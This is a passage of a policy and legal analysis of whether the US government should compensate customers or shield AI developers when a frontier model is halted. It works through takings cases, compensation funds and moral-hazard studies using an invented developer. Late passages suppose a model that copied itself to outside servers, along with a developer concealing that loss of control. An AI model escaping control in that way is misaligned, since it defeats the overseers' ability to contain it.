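The freight broker has an even harder case because it has lost only the benefit of a contract. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). In 1917 Omnia held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at below the market price. Before Allegheny delivered any, the government requisitioned its entire 1918 output of plate and threatened to take over the plant if Allegheny tried to honor the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

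The Court agreed that a contract is property and that the government must pay if it takes one for public use. But the government had taken the steel, not Omnia's right to buy it at the low price. The contract was "not appropriated but ended", and the law gave no remedy for that. The Court also worried that, because the government had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war, it would owe money on Omnia's theory for "an appalling number of existing contracts".

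The broker's claim is weaker than Omnia's because the government would not receive anything Larkfield had promised to the broker. The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim by the cloud reseller.

A year later the Supreme Court ruled for the buyer in *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States*. The government had taken over a half-built ship, along with the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and inspections. The Court reasoned that the government had put itself "in the plaintiff's shoes" and so had taken the contract. Suppose Commerce stopped Larkfield's training run. Larkfield would have a good claim for the value of its computing contract if Commerce then used the rented machines for its own safety tests at the price Larkfield had negotiated, but not if the machines stood idle.

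### The eviction moratorium

The most promising recent case for a halted firm concerns landlords. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants for not paying rent. The ban ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court let a ruling against it take effect and said the challengers were virtually certain to show the agency had exceeded its powers.

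A group of landlords sued for compensation, and the government argued that it owed them nothing because its own order had been unauthorized. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, Prost (2024) rejected this argument for a divided panel of the Federal Circuit. An official's unlawful act can still count as the government's act in a takings claim, and normally does if the official was carrying out a statute in good faith and did not defy an express prohibition by Congress. Otherwise, Prost wrote, the government could occupy someone's property, fight for months to stay, and then refuse to pay because it had no right to be there.

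That holding would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's authority was doubtful, but it would not have been enough. The landlords complained that the government had forced them to house people they had a right to remove, which the court treated as a physical occupation. The government must pay for a physical occupation even if it is temporary, but it did not occupy Anthropic's servers. Prost explained the distinction with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case in which the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop it made them hand over, although it could have banned the sale of raisins without a physical taking. An order to stop selling access to a model is like a ban on selling raisins, while an order to give a government laboratory a copy of the model would be more like taking the crop.

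The exception for express prohibitions could matter under the FRONTIER Act, which has a rule against improvised restrictions. The government could call that rule an express prohibition and argue that an improvised order was therefore not its act. A developer that obeyed such an order might then have no claim against the Treasury and a weaker excuse to offer its customers.

A company that halts after a telephone call, before the formal order, also risks going uncompensated. Prost discusses a 1920 case in which an army general took over a company's property, although Congress had given that power only to the Secretary of War. The government owed nothing for what the general did before the Secretary approved it. If a halt statute gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce alone, the government may not owe compensation for a halt that a deputy requested by telephone.

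The full Federal Circuit voted 7 to 3 in June 2025 not to rehear *Darby*, and the government did not seek Supreme Court review by its November deadline (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, published by a landlords' association that backed the suit). By September 2026 the case covered 2,633 claims and both sides were negotiating a settlement, the trade publication Multifamily Dive reported. The landlords had once asked for $26 billion, but one of their lawyers now expected about $1 billion.

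One difficulty is deciding when the loss period ends. Courts were so backed up after the eviction ban ended that some landlords waited months for a hearing, and their lawyer told Multifamily Dive that the two sides were discussing how far to extend the period. Larkfield's customers would raise the same question about the days it takes to restart a model. Another difficulty is double payment. Tenants' advocates told the Associated Press that landlords had already benefited from $46.5 billion in federal rental aid, while landlords replied that the aid was slow and incomplete (Casey (2026), in *Landlords who were barred from evicting tenants during COVID*). Six years after the order, the landlords in the case were still waiting for a settlement, which is longer than most small businesses could wait.

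### Whether Congress may remove claims without a substitute

Even if the government does not have to pay for the halt itself, Congress might have to give the broker something in exchange for its right to sue Larkfield. The Supreme Court has come close to this question at least twice, but both times the people who lost their right to sue had received a substitute, so the Court did not have to decide whether one was required.

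*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. An American engineering firm claimed that Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million and had obtained court orders freezing Iranian assets to secure payment. In January 1981 the United States agreed to end such lawsuits as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The claims went to a new arbitration tribunal in The Hague, backed by a $1 billion account of Iranian money.

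The Court upheld the arrangement. It found that IEEPA let the president cancel the freezing orders. No statute expressly let him suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had long accepted settlements with foreign governments. The Court also gave weight to the tribunal because it considered it "capable of providing meaningful relief". It left open whether suspending the claims could amount to a taking. A bare compliance shield would give customers who lost their claims no such tribunal.

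*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) upheld the Price-Anderson Act's $560 million cap on total liability for a nuclear accident. People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas had argued that a serious accident could do far more damage than that, leaving victims with a fraction of their losses. The Court held that the cap was a rational way to get private companies to build reactors. It doubted that the Constitution required any substitute for the claims Congress had limited, but it did not decide the point because the Act provided "a reasonably just substitute". The Act assured victims a source of money and did not require them to prove fault after a major accident. Congress had also promised to take whatever action was necessary if losses exceeded the cap.

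A liability shield for AI developers without a compensation fund would probably survive a takings challenge, at least for contracts signed after it passed. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), the Court held that Congress did not commit a taking when it overrode a contract term limiting what employers owed to a pension plan, because private parties cannot use a contract to put their dealings beyond Congress's reach. But *Connolly* did not involve an order to shut down a product, and neither *Dames & Moore* nor *Duke Power* approved a law that left people with nothing. A fund would make the shield much easier to defend, especially against customers who had paid for a guarantee before the law existed.

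### Three compensation schemes

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, who would not supply it without insurance. Congress responded by making the United States the only defendant in lawsuits over vaccine injuries. An injured person first filed a claim with the government and, if that failed, could sue it on any theory of liability that state law allowed against the manufacturer. The government could then recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer.

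More than 40 million people received the 1976 swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the program that December, after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. In 1978 the government stopped requiring claimants with the syndrome to prove negligence, so they had to show only that the vaccine had caused it.

If Congress copied this model, the broker would sue the United States on its contract with Larkfield and could recover the full $10 million. Larkfield would be free of the claim, and the broker would lose almost nothing. But the government would have to honor guarantees it had never seen, which Larkfield's sales staff had written to win customers.

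Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund 11 days after the attacks. The fund paid without proof of fault, but anyone who joined it gave up the right to sue, as FindLaw explained. According to Greenspan and Zins (2004), it paid 2,680 injured people and the survivors of 2,880 people who died. Awards averaged more than $2 million for a death and nearly $400,000 for an injury (JURIST's *Final report on 9/11 victim compensation [US DOJ]* (2004)). Suing was also unattractive because the same statute limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage.

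The Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act of 2001 is the closest precedent for paying a halted firm. The government had grounded all civilian flights after the September 11 attacks. Congress set aside $5 billion for the airlines' losses from the grounding and the slump in travel that followed, and authorized $10 billion in loan guarantees. The Constitution probably did not require this aid. Congress provided it because the airlines were in danger of failing and it wanted them to keep flying.

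The PREP Act's program is much less generous. It pays only for death or serious physical injury, so if Congress copied it for AI, a customer that lost business would get nothing. Unless an official table lists the injury, claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused it. They cannot appeal to a court. By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,760 claims, and the program had decided 8,004, found 149 eligible and paid 90 (HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026)). About a third of the denials were for missing the one-year filing deadline.

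| | Swine flu program | Original September 11th fund | PREP Act program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | People the vaccine injured | Injured people and families of the dead | People with a serious physical injury, and survivors of the dead |
| Right to sue the firm | Removed | Given up on joining | Removed, except for willful misconduct |
| Who paid | Treasury, with recovery from negligent manufacturers | Treasury | Treasury |
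| Amount | About $90 million in total | About $7 billion in total | Eligible losses and expenses only |
| Uptake | About 4,000 claims | 97% of families of the dead | About 1% of decided claims paid |

Anyone who falls ill after a vaccination can file a claim with the PREP Act program, and many of those illnesses would have happened anyway, so the program's low payment rate does not prove that it turned away people with good claims. But when Congress takes away the right to sue and offers a program that pays few applicants, the program does little to make the exchange look fair.

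The September 11th fund had the opposite problem and grew far beyond its original size. Congress reopened it in 2011, largely for people who became ill after exposure to the dust and debris. By July 31, 2026, the reopened fund had received 111,443 claims and awarded $18.38 billion (September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF Program Statistics* (2026)). People can file until October 2090, and total payments have no cap (Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*). A compensation fund for an AI halt should be easier to close, because most business losses appear within months.

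Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the September 11 Victim Compensation Fund, called it "an unqualified success". He also thought it "unlikely - and probably unwise" to set up another without the conditions that followed the attacks, according to an article reproduced in Queensborough Community College's *Chapter 9 : Social Philosophy*. A fund for AI halts would have to work without the national sympathy that the victims received, since its main beneficiaries would be companies.

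### A fund for a 45-day halt

Suppose Congress passes a compliance shield and a compensation fund together, and Commerce then halts Larkfield's model for 45 days. The figures below are invented, but they show how the main choices affect who pays.

Business customers qualify if they had a paid contract for the model on the day of the order, whether they bought from Larkfield or through the reseller. The pharmacy patient who was poisoned after the shutdown also qualifies, and the fund pays for physical injuries in full from a separate budget. Larkfield's investors do not qualify, because they would have shared in the profits if the model had succeeded. The company that rents computers to Larkfield also does not qualify, because Larkfield still owes it $247 million. The case for excluding the reseller's own lost margin is less clear but defensible, because the reseller earned that margin by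 selling this particular model and could have insisted on a better contract.

The fund counts lost profit and the cost of switching to another model. It subtracts insurance payments, credits from Larkfield and any loss the customer could reasonably have avoided. The freight broker claims $10 million. The administrator finds that the broker could have saved $2 million by moving its dispatch desk to a rival's model after 30 days, so its proven loss is $8 million. Subtracting avoidable losses also limits the cost of a longer halt, because most customers will have found a substitute by the third month. The claim excludes the broker's $740,000 in fees because Larkfield has to refund them.

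The fund ignores the first $20,000 of each customer's loss, which keeps out individual subscribers and saves the cost of processing thousands of tiny claims. It then pays half of the rest, up to $5 million. The broker receives $3.99 million. If 610 customers have proven losses of $800 million between them, the fund pays out $294 million:

| Customers | Number | Average proven loss | Average payment | Total paid |
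|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | $30 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Medium, including the broker | 100 | $4 million | $1.99 million | $199 million |
| Small | 500 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $45 million |

The cap saves about $100 million, all of it by reducing payments to the ten largest customers. Those customers recover a sixth of their losses, while the others recover nearly half.

Congress also has to decide what happens if claims exceed the money available. In 2021 it gave the Restaurant Revitalization Fund $28.6 billion, and restaurants applied for more than twice that. Many eligible applicants got nothing, and more than 300 restaurants and other businesses sued for unpaid grants (Moore 2026, *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US*). An AI fund could avoid leaving eligible applicants with nothing by waiting until the filing deadline and then reducing every award by the same percentage.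 Customers in urgent need could receive a small advance.

The $294 million could come from the Treasury or from a levy on frontier developers. The nuclear industry already has such a levy under the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1975 has required each reactor owner to contribute after a major accident at any reactor, but not in advance. If frontier developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a one-time charge of about 0.3% would cover the Larkfield halt. Larkfield, with revenue of $4 billion, would pay about $12 million. Its rivals would object to paying for its mistake, but some of them would have gained customers while its model was offline.

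A levy is harder to justify if the order was a mistake. Suppose an auditor misread a test result and Commerce halted a harmless model. Neither Larkfield nor its rivals created the problem, and the government acted on the public's behalf, so the Treasury should pay.

Even if Larkfield caused the order by hiding a loss of control for three weeks, its customers are no less deserving of compensation. The fund could pay them and then recover the $294 million from Larkfield, much as the 1976 statute let the government recover from a negligent vaccine manufacturer. One government lawsuit would replace up to 610 private ones, and the broker would not have to prove what Larkfield's executives knew. Congress could allow recovery for concealment or gross negligence but not for ordinary mistakes. However, Larkfield might not have the money, since it also owes $247 million for computing. The other developers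 would then cover the shortfall through the levy.

The fund does not pay Larkfield for its own losses. A developer that did nothing wrong could reasonably ask for the same treatment as the airlines. A government loan to cover the computing bill would meet the developer's most urgent need at a lower cost to taxpayers than a grant. Congress could refuse the loan to a developer that had concealed the danger.

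### Whether to pay at all

The main argument for payment is fairness. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court wrote that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government "from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". If a halt prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, but a few hundred customers bear much of the cost. The courts have not applied that principle to most closures, but Congress could. Officials may also take more care before issuing an order if they know that the government will pay. That effect would be weak if the money came from the Judgment Fund, the standing federal account that pays most court awards against the government, because the Commerce Department's budget would be unaffected.

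One argument against compensation is its cost. The *Darby* dissent warned that the eviction ban could cost the government more than $50 billion, and a government that expected a bill that large might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. Regulation also causes business losses every day, and the government rarely pays for them. A company that loses money because inspectors close its supplier's factory has to absorb the loss or recover it from the supplier.

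Large customers can also protect themselves. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can keep a second model ready and spread an occasional loss over many years of profit. A clinic with 12 employees probably cannot do either, and its supplier will not negotiate with it. This difference is a good reason for a low cap, and perhaps for excluding the largest customers.

The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an argument against a broad liability shield without a compensation fund. Airlines lost billions of dollars during the grounding. The government did not compensate them, but Boeing set aside more than $8 billion for concessions to its customers. A shield that barred every claim arising from the order would have taken away much of the airlines' bargaining power. If Congress does not want to pay for an AI halt, it can still let customers enforce guarantees that expressly cover one.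 The broker could then recover its $10 million from Larkfield if its contract included such a guarantee.

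## Whether a liability shield encourages carelessness: theory and measurements

The moral hazard that a compliance shield creates depends on what else the developer stands to lose in a halt.

A liability shield could have four effects. Developers may take less care before an order, and they may obey faster once it arrives. Their sales staff may promise customers more than they would if the company had to pay for broken promises. Officials may issue orders too freely if the people who bear the losses cannot object.

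### When a shield changes the decision to obey

Suppose that a developer has just received a halt order. For each day it obeys, it loses revenue *r* and expects to owe customers and partners a further *c* in claims. A shield blocks a share *s* of those claims, from 0 (no shield) to 1 (a full shield). For each day it defies the order, it expects to pay a civil penalty *p* and to suffer other sanctions worth *k*, such as prison for its executives. The developer obeys if

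*r* + (1 − *s*)*c* < *p* + *k*

A full shield lowers the left side from *r* + *c* to *r*, so it changes the decision only when *p* + *k* lies between those two amounts. The developer defies the order even with a shield if the sanctions total less than *r*, and obeys even without one if they total more than *r* + *c*.

Larkfield earns $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, nearly all of it from the halted model. Most of its customers signed standard terms, so this example assumes that it expects to pay only $135 million in claims over a 45-day halt, or $3 million a day. Obeying the halt would then cost about $14 million a day without a shield and about $11 million with one. The $247 million compute bill doesn't affect this choice, because Larkfield owes it whether or not it obeys.

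The FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty is $10 million a day for a single violation. Without a shield, Larkfield would therefore obey only if it judged the other sanctions to be as bad as losing more than $4 million a day. With a full shield, that threshold would fall to $1 million. Since willful defiance would also be a crime, Larkfield's executives would probably obey in both cases. Under Lieu's bill, the maximum fine of $20 million a day exceeds the $14 million a day that obeying would cost Larkfield without a shield.

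Fines of this size look small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July 2026, or about $274 million a day. If each company earned half of that, a $20 million fine would equal about 15% of what one of them would lose each day under an order that stopped all its revenue. Halting one model would cost less, because the company could keep selling others, as Anthropic did in June. Even so, a company of that size would obey mainly because of the criminal law, the courts and its relationship with the government. Its standard terms keep *c* so low that a shield would hardly matter.

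The inequality weakens the case for a shield, because raising the penalty by $3 million a day would affect Larkfield's decision exactly as much as blocking $3 million a day in claims, and customers would keep their claims. A firm that obeys never pays the higher penalty. The best reply is that penalties work only on a firm that can pay them. A startup that expects customers' claims to bankrupt it if it obeys may gamble on defying the order, because the worst a fine could do is also bankrupt it.

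A firm that intends to obey may also delay for a day while its lawyers read its contracts. Larkfield would gain little by waiting, because the contracts determine how much it will owe, not whether it must obey, and the lawyers can read them after it stops. Delay makes more sense when the order is ambiguous, because the contracts could then affect which customers Larkfield keeps connected. No study seems to have measured whether liability protection makes firms obey faster, and Anthropic's quick shutdown in June is only one case.

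### How much incentive a shield removes

Before any order, the developer decides how much to spend on avoiding one. A halt costs it *r* + *c* a day without a shield and *r* with a full one, so a full shield reduces the incentive to avoid an order by *c*/(*r* + *c*). If *r* is 100 and *c* is 25, the daily cost falls from 125 to 100, or 20%. For Larkfield the reduction is 21%.

Individual contracts differ widely from that average, and a shield weakens incentives most for the firms it helps most. Over 45 days, the freight broker would pay Larkfield about $740,000 in fees, but its claim for lost profit is $10 million. A full shield would remove 93% of what the halt costs Larkfield on that contract. A developer whose customers all signed terms like Anthropic's faces few claims, so a shield would barely change its incentive.

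A 20% weaker incentive can reduce care by more or less than 20%, depending on what the care costs. Suppose an extra round of testing would lower the chance of a 45-day halt from 10% to 6.5%. Without a shield, a halt costs Larkfield $630 million, so the testing is worth about $22 million to it. With a full shield, a halt costs $495 million, and the testing is worth about $17 million. If the testing costs $20 million, the shield leads Larkfield to skip it. If it costs $5 million, Larkfield does it with or without the shield.

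The formula leaves out the other costs a dangerous model can create for its developer, above all claims by people the model harms. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), argued for making those claims much stronger. Ordinary damages do little to deter a catastrophe so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil therefore proposed punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could have been a disaster, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have the money.

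A halt resembles those smaller harms in that it comes when officials think a disaster is close and the developer is still solvent. Someone who accepts Weil's reasoning might therefore want Larkfield to pay for the halt and oppose a shield. But customers' claims are a poor measure of danger. A model that came close to killing thousands of people would cost its developer little if the customers had signed standard terms, and a mistaken halt of a harmless model could bring enormous claims from a few hospitals that had negotiated well. Weil's punitive damages would vary with the risk, and a shield that covers only obeying the order would leave them in place.

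### Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits

The closest measurements of how a liability shield affects carefulness come from medicine. During the period economists have studied, active-duty service members could not sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, as could any patient at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate how immunity affects treatment.

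A direct comparison could mislead, because soldiers differ from other patients and may choose where they go for care. Frakes and Gruber therefore used closures of military hospitals, which pushed patients toward civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Their online appendix lists 15 closed hospitals and describes about 2.45 million admissions between 2003 and 2013. A closure cut a nearby patient's chance of admission to any military hospital by 23%. Treatment of active-duty patients, who could sue once they moved to a civilian hospital, then became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

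From this and related comparisons, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity lowers inpatient spending by 5% with no measurable harm to patients, though they called the evidence suggestive. The likely explanation is that doctors order some tests and procedures mainly to protect themselves, and order fewer when the patient cannot sue.

Of the medical studies, this one comes closest to testing a full shield, and its result favors supporters of shields. But fewer than 1 in 200 of these patients died within 90 days, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. The doctors also treated patients who could sue, and habits formed with them may have protected the soldiers. Larkfield has one testing program for its model, so if any group could sue, the care the company took to avoid those lawsuits would benefit everyone. A full shield would leave no such group, except for foreign customers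 whose contracts an American statute might not reach.

The evidence on damage caps is less reassuring. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black used 22 indicators of avoidable harm to patients to compare hospitals in those states with hospitals in 26 states that adopted no cap in the same years. They found that payouts per physician fell by 31% after the caps and that avoidable harm rose by 16%, according to Needleman (2022) in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*.

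Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell in 2015, found the result somewhat surprising because lawsuits should have little influence on doctors. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, insurance usually pays, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on that doctor's own record. The draft reported a gradual rise of 10% to 15%, with no visible increase in deaths. Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in the five states could have caused the rise.

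Reviews of the wider research, however, found little evidence that reducing liability worsens care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) collected 37 studies, most of which found no link between the threat of lawsuits and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally do not worsen patients' outcomes. A hospital association funded that review, and hospitals benefit from caps.

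A study may also find no link because it was too small to detect one. Needleman, who was arguing against California's cap, made this objection to the 2020 review. He added that in all but one of its studies of malpractice reforms, the estimates were consistent with worse care when doctors faced less liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledged the same problem in their own review.

The 16% rise that followed a 31% fall in payouts can't be scaled down to Larkfield's 21%, because the percentages measure different things. Payouts are only part of what keeps doctors careful, whereas the 21% already takes account of Larkfield's lost revenue. Comparing what doctors and developers lose when something goes wrong is more useful. A surgeon who injures a patient usually goes on operating and billing, but a halted developer loses its main product for weeks. A shield would not restore that revenue,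 so I expect it would weaken a developer's care less than a cap weakens a doctor's. But even a small loss of care at a frontier developer could, in the worst case, contribute to a catastrophe, while the same loss in a hospital causes a few more injuries.

### Broken promises and backup plans

A shield also makes it less risky for a developer to overpromise. Larkfield's sales staff could offer the broker guaranteed service and full compensation for lost profits, knowing that the shield would cancel the guarantee during a halt. A customer with good lawyers would notice and pay less for the guarantee, but a small clinic might miss the problem and build its appointments system around a promise that is worth less than it looks. Congress could require contracts to state prominently that a halt order voids the guarantee.

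Customers who know they cannot sue have more reason to protect themselves, and there is good evidence from aviation that people do. In 1994 Congress barred product-liability suits against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. A typical manufacturer had faced as many as 900 suits a year in the early 1980s, but only about 80 a year by 2001.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the age limit as a natural experiment. A manufacturer can do little about the design of a plane it built 18 years ago, so if old planes became safer when the right to sue ended, the improvement must have come from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 planes from a registry of more than 210,000, covering 1982 to 2003, and found that losing the right to sue lowered the chance of an accident by about 11%. The figure in the published version was 13.6%, according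 to Tabarrok's 2013 blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* on Marginal Revolution.

The result held up in several checks. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no fall in accidents. The estimate for planes that turned 18 after the law passed was almost the same as for the whole fleet. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but this estimate was too uncertain to be conclusive by itself. Behavior also changed in ways that fit the explanation. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

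The study does not show whether shielded companies become careless, because the manufacturers had designed these planes long before the shield took effect. They also stayed liable for each new plane's first 18 years, so they still had reason to design new ones carefully. The findings apply better to Larkfield's customers. A freight broker that cannot sue has more reason to keep a second model ready or train its dispatchers to work without one. But it can only reduce its losses from a halt, whereas a pilot can prevent a crash by being careful.

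In Helland and Tabarrok's theoretical model, it is also true that no division of the loss gives both sides a full incentive to prevent it. If Larkfield had to pay 60% of the broker's loss, it would ignore the other 40% when deciding how carefully to test, and the broker would ignore 60% when deciding whether to pay for a backup. A full shield corrects the broker's incentive but removes Larkfield's. Adding a compensation fund that pays half of each loss would not restore Larkfield's incentive, and it would weaken the broker's unless the fund subtracts losses that the broker could have avoided.

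### When officials do not bear the cost

Neither of the July bills makes the officials who issue a halt order pay for it. A shield would not change that, but it could change who fights a mistaken order. Ending the halt a day early saves Larkfield $14 million without a shield and $11 million with one, so a shielded developer has somewhat less reason to demand a hearing. With a shield, the broker bears its whole loss, so it has more reason to object, but the FRONTIER Act gives it no obvious role in the hearing. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that challenged the June order, had to bring its own lawsuit. Congress could let customers submit evidence whenever the department reviews an order.

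Making the government pay would give officials a stronger reason for restraint, but it would also encourage wasteful investment. Suppose a farmer can spend $100,000 on a barn that would add $110,000 to the value of the farm, and there is a 20% chance that the government will take the land for a road and demolish the barn. On average the barn adds only $88,000, so building it is wasteful. A farmer who expects full compensation will build it anyway, because they will receive $110,000 of value whether or not the road comes, while one who expects no compensation will not build because they have to take the risk into account.

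*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) shows that if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how owners use it, paying them no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. When owners can influence the decision, neither rule is generally efficient.

A developer can make a halt order more or less likely. If the government promised to cover all its losses, Larkfield would have less reason to hold back a model that officials were likely to halt. If Larkfield expected no compensation, it might try to make the model too important to halt, for example by building it into hospitals and power grids as fast as possible. A compliance shield would weaken Larkfield's caution less than full compensation would, because Larkfield would still lose its revenue, but it would not reduce the incentive to make the model too important to halt.

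Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, argued, against the earlier result, that the compensation rule need not affect how much landowners invest. In his model, landowners take the cost of compensation into account because they also pay the taxes that fund it. That reasoning would apply only weakly to a levy on frontier developers. In the earlier example, Larkfield would pay about $12 million (4%) of the $294 million fund for its own halt, and its rivals would pay the rest.

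*Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that some legal scholars would rather leave owners to buy private insurance against government takings. An insurer could charge a careless developer more. But many insurers currently exclude losses from government orders.

When highly pathogenic bird flu reaches an American poultry farm, the government has the flock destroyed and pays the owner the birds' market value. During the outbreak of 2014 and 2015, the Department of Agriculture at first paid in full, even if a farm had no plan for keeping the virus out. In the outbreak that began in 2022, 67 commercial farms had been infected at least twice by November 2024, and 19 of them three or more times, according to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024).

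The department had paid about $227 million in indemnity to farms with repeat infections, out of $1.25 billion in indemnity and compensation. An announcement by APHIS, the department's animal health agency, gives a higher figure of over $365 million out of nearly $1.1 billion, and neither document explains the difference. Farms with repeat infections therefore received between about 18% and 33% of the money, although these 67 farms were about 1 in 18 of the producers who received payments. Farm size may partly explain their disproportionate share, since a large commercial farm has more birds to lose.

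APHIS worried that farmers would neglect precautions because they expected the government to keep paying. The payments are consistent with that but do not prove it. Some farms are in riskier places, such as near wetlands that attract wild waterfowl, and the agency accepted that even a farm with perfect precautions can be reinfected. It also had no similar group of unpaid farms to compare with the paid ones.

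Paying a farmer for destroyed birds is more like paying Larkfield for its lost revenue than like shielding it from customers' claims. A shield leaves the developer with a much larger share of its own loss, so the poultry figures are a reason for caution mainly about grants to halted developers.

### Protection that depends on earlier conduct

The Department of Agriculture kept paying farmers but attached conditions. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had a biosecurity plan and were following it. From 2018, state officials had to audit the plan and its paperwork at least every two years. The department eventually decided that paperwork could not show how well a farm carried out its plan.

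The rule that took effect on December 31, 2024 requires a previously infected farm to pass an inspection before restocking if it wants payment for another infection. The inspection is normally in person, with further checks by video every six months until the state is free of the disease. According to APHIS, a farmer who does not make the corrections an audit recommends receives no payment for later infections in the same outbreak.

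The department pointed out that previously infected farms with voluntary audits had no new infections within 180 days. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because farmers who volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than others, and because the risk from migrating birds changes with the season.

For AI, a condition of this kind could do more than limit the damage from a shield. Take the same extra round of testing, and suppose that Congress protects only developers that have done it. The table gives Larkfield's expected loss from a halt under each rule:

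| Rule | Without the testing | With the testing | What the testing is worth to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $63 million | $41 million | $22 million |
| Full shield | $49.5 million | $32.2 million | $17.3 million |
| Shield only for developers that do the testing | $63 million | $32.2 million | $30.8 million |

The conditional shield gives Larkfield a stronger reason to test than no shield, because testing now makes a halt less likely and cheaper. This stronger incentive covers only precautions that the statute names and somebody checks. For any other precaution, a developer that qualifies has the same weakened incentive as under a full shield. Larkfield would then have good reason to spend its safety budget on the precautions an inspector checks.

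Medical research offers some support for setting a standard rather than only adjusting damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) examines changes in how states define negligent treatment. It finds signs that care improved when the law expected doctors to meet a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages or after changes that arguably tolerated lower standards.

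A condition is useful in an emergency only if the developer already knows whether it qualifies. The poultry rule is a possible model. A farm in the buffer zone around an outbreak does not need a new audit before moving birds in if it has passed one in the previous six months. If an AI developer held a similar certificate, its general counsel could check the expiry date when the order arrived. Customers could not later ask an arbitrator to decide whether the testing had been good enough, unless the developer had obtained the certificate dishonestly.

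The auditors in the FRONTIER Act could issue such certificates, but the bill requires audits only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. Larkfield, with $4 billion, would have to volunteer for one. The poultry rule similarly exempts smaller farms, such as egg farms with fewer than 75,000 birds, which can receive payment without a plan or an audit. This exemption does little harm in poultry because more than 97% of turkeys and 99% of broiler chickens live on farms above the size limits. It could matter more in AI, because a small developer's claims may be large compared with its revenue.

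Withdrawing protection from a developer that hides a danger would also weaken its incentive to hide it. In the earlier case of the model that copied itself to outside servers, suppose that reporting the problem brings a 60% chance of a 45-day halt. If Larkfield keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that officials find out and halt the model anyway. Without a shield, reporting costs Larkfield $378 million on average and silence costs $189 million, so silence saves it $189 million. A full shield reduces that saving to about $149 million, and a shield that Larkfield loses if it conceals the problem reduces it to $108 million.

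On these invented figures, a developer still makes more money by concealing a loss of control, because the claims are smaller than the lost revenue. Deterring concealment would also take fines or prison for hiding the loss of control, along with liability for whatever the copied model did in the meantime. But even the unconditional shield makes concealment less attractive than it would be with no shield. Engstrom wrote in Jotwell that many experts think malpractice liability similarly discourages doctors from disclosing their errors. A shield could therefore encourage a developer to report problems while weakening its incentive to prevent them.

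If the shield covered only the act of stopping, the bank could still sue over its drained accounts, so Larkfield would still have that reason to be careful. Congress would still have to decide whether customers can sue over careless testing that prompted the order. If they can, a careless developer would still have to pay but a careful one should not, roughly as in the last row of the table.

The difference is that an arbitrator would decide who had been careful, perhaps years later. If Larkfield expected to lose a third of the $135 million to legal fees and mistaken awards even after testing properly, the shield would save it only $90 million. An advance certificate would save it the full $135 million but would also protect a developer whose carelessness the inspector missed.
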